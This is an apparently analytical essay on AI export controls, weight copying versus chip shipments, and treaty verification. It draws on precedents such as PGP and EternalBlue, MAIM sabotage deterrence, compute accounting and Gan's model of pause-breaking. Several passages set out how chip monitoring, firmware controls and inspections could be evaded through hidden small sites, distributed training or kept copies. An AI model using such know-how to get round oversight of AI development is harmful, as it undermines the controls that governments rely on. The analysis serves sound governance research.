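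The list of controlled items that the Union adopted with the regulation had no entry for model weights. A European developer could therefore probably have sent an ordinary closed model to most countries without a licence, unless it knew of a military use or its own government had added a national control. Europe has more influence over hardware. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, and the Dutch government has kept them out of China since 2019. This limits how quickly China can make chips to run a model, but it does not stop anyone from copying one.

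### Do the controls buy time?

Supporters can point to China's shortage of advanced chips, which export controls on chipmaking machines have prolonged. The new rule could worsen that shortage. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule might cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by 44 to 62 billion dollars next year, according to The Vanguard USA. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the rule would not affect total revenue because other customers were already waiting for the chips. If both are right, tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips will go to data centres that don't serve Chinese companies.

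Critics answer that the controls don't stop some chips from reaching Chinese companies, and not only because of smuggling. On 31 May 2026 BIS issued guidance that exporters need a licence to sell advanced chips to Chinese companies' subsidiaries outside China. That had been the law since November 2023, according to Greenberg Traurig's *'Enforcement Pause' Has Limits* (2026). *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026), by the Washington think tank FDD, infers from the guidance's wording that American firms had been making such sales for over a year. It gives no count of the chips, but the guidance did allow companies to keep using chips they had already bought.

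BIS was also slow to act on rented computing power. In January 2025, analysts on the ChinaTalk podcast episode *EMERGENCY EDITION* said that ByteDance was a top customer of several American cloud companies and that Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data centres in a few years. The Diffusion Rule they were discussing would have limited such projects, but BIS didn't enforce it, so Chinese companies could keep renting for another 22 months.

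Another objection is that controls push other countries to build substitutes. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that Chinese firms stepped up work on their own AI chips after the first American bans in 2022, and that officials in Washington came to believe selling H200s might slow this effort. Events in 2026 give that idea little support, since Beijing kept most of the H200s out and told its companies to buy Chinese chips. But the earlier bans may explain Beijing's response, because they gave it good reason not to rely on American suppliers again.

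One precedent Woodward and Rogoyski offer is the US restrictions on exports of strong encryption in the 1990s. The methods spread anyway through academic papers and free software, and by 2000 the United States had dropped most of the restrictions. The comparison fits open-weight models well because anyone can copy them, but it fits chips poorly because only a few factories can make them.

Their other precedent is satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and could still deny it in a crisis, so Europe, Russia and China built their own systems. Countries that depend on Claude or ChatGPT are in a similar position. After the June order, the French president warned that European governments couldn't build on models that someone might switch off overnight. But Europe's Galileo system didn't begin offering services until 2016. If a substitute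 for AI models takes that long, an export control can give the country imposing it years of influence, even while it drives customers away.

The lag between Chinese models and the frontier is weaker evidence that the controls work than China's shortage of chips is. AISI estimates that open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese, had moved closer to the frontier in hacking ability by July 2026. The controls therefore haven't widened that gap, though it might have narrowed more without them. They seem to have limited how many people China can serve with AI, and how many large experiments its developers can run at once, more than they have limited the quality of its best model.

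The November rule may provide better evidence, because it will test Chinese companies' warnings that losing foreign chips would delay their next models. Suppose BIS refuses most of the licences that existing operators need by 17 February 2027, and the operators obey. If several Chinese developers then release their next models late, the rule would be the most likely cause. If they keep to their usual pace, they either found other chips or depended on the rented ones less than they claimed.

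## Which assumptions about moving physical goods fail for digital copies?

American and European law both treat sending a model file abroad as an export, just like shipping a crate of machinery. Controls on physical goods assume, for example, that the sender no longer has the goods after shipping them, that customs officers can open the box, and that an enemy can sink the ship. Of the six such assumptions that matter for AI, most fail for model weights, while most still hold for chips, though some only loosely.

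### Six assumptions, for weights and for chips

A developer that uploads its model weights to Malaysia keeps the original, and the copy works just as well, whereas a company that ships a chip there no longer has it. A government can therefore share a model with ten allies without running short, which it couldn't do with fighter jets. Even chips that stay in place are exclusive, because other customers can't use a cluster while one company is renting it.

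Larger physical shipments also take longer. At the rate worked out earlier for 100,000 chips, a million would need about 155 freighter flights, and Nvidia would need two months to make them. With model weights, each server that has the file can send it to one that doesn't. If every transfer of Kimi K3 takes 21 minutes, one copy becomes 1,024 after ten rounds, or three and a half hours. A file ten times larger would take ten times as long to send, but doubling the number of copies would add only one more round.

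Customs officers can inspect goods at ports and airports, but they don't see a model file cross the border, and an encrypted one looks much like a bank's nightly backup. The best place to stop the file is where it would leave the data centre. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests using strong security to keep the model's weights inside one data centre, then monitoring that site closely. Chips are best controlled at the factory, because a few plants make virtually all high-end AI chips, as *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) notes. Control weakens once the chips reach dealers. Smugglers, for example, probably took hundreds of thousands of them to China.

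Governments can count physical stocks such as tanks or grain, but they can't reliably count copies of a file that fits on a pocket-sized drive. Even the developer may not know how many exist if backups, cloud hosts and researchers' laptops all hold some. Chips are much easier to count. According to Scher and Thiergart, inspectors could start immediately by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that they stay there.

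Undeclared data centres are harder to monitor than declared ones, but experts disagree about how much harder. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, a proposal for how rival states might restrain one another's AI projects, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) say that satellite images would easily reveal them. Scher and Thiergart think secret sites may be difficult to detect and would rather track every chip from the factory. The difficulty probably depends on the size of the site. By HPE's figures, 100,000 chips draw about 183 megawatts, which is hard to hide, while 5,000 draw about 9 megawatts, no more than many ordinary data centres and factories.

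A country can demand the return of a ship it has lent, but a borrower who returns a file can keep a copy. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, warn that a leak or theft of a powerful model's weights could seriously weaken the US government's ability to respond to an emergency. A provider can still withdraw a hosted model, as the June 2026 shutdown showed. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026), a paper about privacy tests, likewise distinguishes a service, which a provider can retrain or withdraw when attackers find new methods, from released weights, which it can't withdraw.

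Police can seize stolen chips if they find them, and manufacturers might be able to disable the rest. Hendrycks and colleagues propose new firmware, the low-level software built into a chip. With it, a chip would estimate its location from the time signals take to reach known landmarks, and would need regular signed permission to keep working. They expect this to reduce smuggling but not end it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) that owners could decline to install the new firmware.

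Destroying warships weakens a navy until it builds more, but deleting an AI model's weights would achieve little if someone has a backup. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) raises the possibility that states could dismantle data centres and chip factories, much as countries destroyed warships under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. That would remove a capability for years.

| Assumption | Weights | Chips |
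|---|---|---|
| The sender loses what the receiver gains | Fails | Holds |
| Transit time grows with quantity | Holds for file size, fails for the number of copies | Holds, but shipping is seldom the slowest step |
| Shipments pass points of inspection | Fails at borders, may hold at the data centre's exit | Holds at the factory, weaker after sale |
| Inspectors can count the stock | Fails once copies leave a guarded site | Holds for declared sites, doubtful for small hidden ones |
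| The owner can recover the goods | Fails, except for access to a hosted model | Holds if someone can find or disable the chips |
| Destroying the stock removes the capability | Fails if one copy survives | Mostly holds, because rebuilding is slow |

### Why a copy is still not instant

A copied model is useless until its new owner has enough chips to run it, and its advantage shrinks while the owner looks for them. Suppose a state steals the best closed model on the day of its release and needs five months to get it running at scale. If open-weight models catch up in six to eight months, the state has only one to three months to use it before anyone can download a model that is about as good.

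However, the weights don't wear out. A ministry that uses a model to translate documents can keep using the same file for years, unless newer models change what it needs. A model's age matters most when the state is competing with someone, for example in finding and fixing software flaws.

A thief may also lack the developer's serving code, the tools connected to the model, later corrections and the next version. An experienced team can write much of the missing software, but that takes time.

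### PGP and the export law of 1991

People have copied controlled software across borders before. In June 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy"), a free program that encrypts messages. American law classed strong encryption as a munition, so exporting it required a licence. Other people put PGP on the internet, and it soon spread abroad.

US authorities began a criminal investigation of Zimmermann in 1993 and dropped it in January 1996 without charging him. The investigation had no effect on the copies already in use. In 1995, MIT Press published the source code as a book, which was a legal way to export the program because the government did not restrict printed books as it did software. Volunteers in Europe later scanned a printed version of a newer release and turned it back into working software.

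PGP is a good precedent for open-weight models. In both cases, the creator chooses to publish and can't undo it, and a government can punish the person who released the file but can't retrieve the copies. PGP is a poor precedent for closed models, whose developers spend heavily to keep the weights secret.

Large AI models are also much bigger than PGP and harder to recreate. PGP fitted on a floppy disk and ran on a home computer, while Kimi K3 would fill about a million floppy disks. Printed with two characters for each byte and 3,000 characters a page, its weights would take up about a billion pages, so exporting them in print, as was done with PGP's source code, would not work. The mathematics behind PGP was already public, and a good programmer could have written a similar program from scratch. Recreating a large model's weights from a published description requires a training cluster.

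### EternalBlue, from leak to attack in 28 days

The leak of EternalBlue is closer to the theft of a closed model. EternalBlue was a secret US National Security Agency (NSA) tool that broke into computers through a flaw in Windows. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had been advertising stolen NSA tools since August 2016, and it published EternalBlue on 14 April 2017. On 12 May, 28 days later, attackers used the tool to spread WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded payment. WannaCry reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted British hospitals. The United States and Britain later blamed North Korea.

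The NSA still had its own copy, but it could not recall the published copies or control who used them. The same could happen to a developer whose weights leaked. The case also suggests that a technically capable state can turn a leaked tool into a working attack within weeks, at least when the tool is small and nearly ready to use.

Defenders could block EternalBlue with a software patch, but no patch would do the same for a stolen general model. Microsoft released its patch on 14 March, two months before WannaCry, and computers that had installed it were safe from the exploit. Software companies can fix the flaws that a stolen model finds, but whoever holds the model can use it to look for others, and can still use it to write code or analyse documents.

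The malware that used EternalBlue also needed no chips of its own, because it ran on its victims' computers. Few of those 200,000 machines would have had enough memory for a leading model. People who download stolen weights need suitable servers, which gives governments a chance to stop some of them from using the file.

### Would the threat of sabotage work?

Hendrycks and colleagues apply the physical side of AI to deterrence. They argue that no great power would let a rival build superintelligence, which they define as AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. The rival could use it to dominate everyone else, or lose control of it and put everyone in danger. Other states would therefore sabotage the project, and because each state expects this, none would try to build superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the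 nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

They describe an escalating series of attacks. Spies would first find out what the rival was doing. Insiders or hackers could then tamper with the training data, corrupt the weights or make chips fail more often. More open attacks would target cooling systems and power plants, and missiles would be a last resort. They say that no above-ground data centre can currently withstand hypersonic missiles. Burying one would take three to five times as long as a normal build and raise the project's total cost to several hundred billion dollars.

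The Iranian drone strikes on Amazon's sites in March 2026 support the claim that data centres are vulnerable. The UAE has reportedly responded by planning underground sites and air defences. This is less encouraging for the theory of Hendrycks and colleagues, who want states to agree not to fortify large data centres so that rivals can still threaten them.

An obvious objection is that backups and dispersed sites would survive an attack. Take the training run from earlier that needs 145 days on 100,000 chips, and suppose a missile destroys the cluster on day 100. If the developer has sent a checkpoint abroad every day, it loses at most a day's progress. It still has 45 days of work left for 100,000 chips. If it has another 20,000 chips elsewhere, it can finish in

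45 × (100,000 ÷ 20,000) = 225 days,

so the run ends on day 325 instead of day 145.

The same example also supports the authors' reply. The weights survived, but the attack delayed the model by six months, which could be the developer's whole lead. A developer without spare chips would have to wait much longer, and the attacker could hit the replacement cluster too. Large clusters are hard to hide, as Epoch AI's tracking of them shows. An attacker that can keep finding them doesn't need to find every copy of the unfinished weights.

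The reply is much weaker once training ends, because a finished model the size of Kimi K3 fits on two servers, which could be in almost any office building. An attacker might still limit how many people could use the model, but probably couldn't eliminate it. Sabotage therefore has to happen before training ends, so the attacker needs good intelligence about how far training has progressed.

Scher and Thiergart expect advances in distributed training to let many data centres act as one, which would also weaken the threat. If twenty sites with 5,000 chips each could do the job of one cluster, an attacker would have to find and disable many targets that look like ordinary commercial buildings. Current long-distance links are too slow for this to work well in the largest training runs, so this is more of a future concern.

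Secrecy can also weaken deterrence. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend cyberattacks partly because training runs are unpredictable, so the victim may mistake sabotage for an ordinary fault. Such an attack could delay a project without provoking a war, but a state that doesn't know it has been attacked has no reason to change its plans. Their series of attacks also includes stealing the weights, which helps the thief catch up but leaves the rival's project intact.

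Deterrence works only if each state knows what its rivals would do, and the United States has not said what it would do. Gekker and colleagues note that the US government can usually identify who carried out a major cyberattack but finds it harder to prove this in public.

The objection that a state could restore its models from backups is right about finished models and persuasive about small ones. It is less convincing for a frontier model still in training, because destroying a few large sites could set the owner back months or years. MAIM could therefore plausibly delay a new capability, but it is poorly suited to removing one that already exists.

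### Why treaties count chips

Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that states would honour a voluntary pause, because each would fear that the others were working in secret. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, think inspections could provide enough assurance. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and requires approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Epoch AI estimates that even Kimi K2.5's training used almost six times the 10²⁴ limit.

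The treaty would check compliance by monitoring chips, since training a frontier model takes thousands of them and they are expensive and specialised. Any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a monitored facility. 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, according to the training-time formula.

Inspectors also have to know what the chips in a monitored facility are doing. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which the operator records every job and inspectors rerun a sample of them to check the records. The operator then has to show that too few hours are left over for a banned training run. At an effective 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, one H100 does 1.44 × 10¹⁸ an hour, so a banned run takes

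10²⁴ ÷ (1.44 × 10¹⁸) = about 694,000 chip-hours.

A data centre with 10,000 chips has 87.6 million chip-hours a year, and its operator would have to account for more than 99 per cent of them.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six independent kinds of check. Three use equipment: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on whistleblowers, national intelligence services and interviews with staff. States could start using these three with little preparation. The technical checks need much more research before they could stop a determined state from cheating.

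Inspectors can watch a technician wipe a disk containing a model's weights, and a checksum can confirm that the disk held the right file, but neither proves that no other copy exists. Barnett argues that a state might be unable to convince others that it had deleted every copy, even if it had. The leading open models take up only about a terabyte, and training normally creates extra copies.

The MIRI proposals try to stop a dangerous model before anyone trains it, because if it already existed, inspectors would have to monitor every machine able to run it. The draft treaty lets groups of chips with the processing power of up to 16 H100s stay outside monitored facilities. Two servers with eight H200s each have about that much processing power, so they could legally stay outside, and together they have enough memory to run Kimi K3. The draft allows this because it permits the use of existing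 models. Containing a dangerous model of that size would be more intrusive, because governments would have to track pairs of servers around the world.

Better training methods would cause a similar problem. Scher and colleagues assume that the number of operations needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year, so the largest cluster that can safely go unmonitored shrinks at the same rate. A limit of 16 chips would fall to about five after one year, two after two years, and less than one after three. Their treaty therefore also restricts research into more efficient training. This research may be harder to inspect than hardware because a researcher can work on an idea without a large cluster.

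### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI chips to enriched uranium because both are hard to make and determine how much a state can do. The comparison is useful mainly because states have decades of experience inspecting nuclear material. As Baker (2023) describes in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, states declare how much material they have and where, and international inspectors visit to measure it, check the layout of buildings and install surveillance equipment.

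Nuclear inspectors were good at checking declared sites, but the original system repeatedly failed to detect secret ones, and Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections. Governments then gave inspectors more power to investigate undeclared sites. Baker found no known major failures in the strongest systems now in wide use, but he had only a few known attempts at serious cheating to judge them by.

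Baker concludes that checking large-scale AI training could become about as manageable as checking nuclear material if engineers first develop secure ways to inspect chips without exposing companies' secrets. He recommends starting with a limited system, because the strongest nuclear inspections grew out of weaker ones.

His conclusion applies to chips, not to finished weights. Hendrycks and colleagues compare weights to secret weapons designs and instructions for making biological weapons, which anyone can keep using once they are public. Even a nuclear inspector who can weigh a country's uranium cannot prove that the country no longer has a weapons design.

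### How soon could a party resume?

A state that leaves a treaty can restart quickly if it has kept its chips and its latest checkpoint. Scher and colleagues accept this weakness in their plan, which lets the parties keep their chips and relies on inspection and enforcement. If the parties instead decommissioned their chips and the factories that make them, a state might need a decade or more to rebuild, but everyone would lose the use of existing AI.

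Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, uses a mathematical model to ask how much warning the other side would have. In his example, a leader and a follower six months behind both pause, and then the follower secretly resumes. It progresses through its own research and by learning from the leader's existing work, though the second source dries up as it catches up. In a simple version of the model,

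months to catch up = ln(1 + u) ÷ d,

where u is the follower's progress from the leader's work divided by its progress from its own research at the start, and d is the share of the gap that the leader's work closes each month. With u at 3.92 and d at 0.133, the follower needs 12 months.

The follower would need less time after a long pause, because both countries keep adding chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, but that research speeds up only with its square root and so doubles every year. If the follower's own research is twice as fast, u is halved. The simple formula gives results close to his full model's:

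| Length of pause before cheating | Speed of the follower's own research | Catch-up time, simple formula | Catch-up time, full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1× | 12.0 months | 12.0 months |
| 12 months | 2× | 8.2 months | 8.6 months |
| 24 months | 4× | 5.1 months | 5.7 months |

Detecting cheating on a treaty within ten months would therefore give the leader enough warning at the start of the pause, but not a year later. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader from the beginning, it would catch up in 4.4 months.

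Gan adds invented values for what each country gains from cooperating, cheating and monitoring. With these, the agreement stays worthwhile to both sides for almost 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to about 32 months, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a five-year pause, which under his assumptions would need much cheaper monitoring or other changes.

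These dates aren't forecasts, and Gan says he did not base his values for survival and strategic control on evidence. His model also sets a low standard for success. At the start of the pause, a 32 per cent chance of catching a cheat in time is enough to make cheating unattractive on average, but a state that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 per cent of the time. A government that considers the danger catastrophic would want a much higher chance of catching a cheat in time, and therefore more monitoring.

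The parties could also limit how many chips they add. In Gan's model, the warning time shrinks only because computing power grows, so if neither side added any, then two years into the pause the follower would still need 12 months to catch up. Such a limit would be easier to check than the deletion of weights, because inspectors could count new chips at the few factories that make them.
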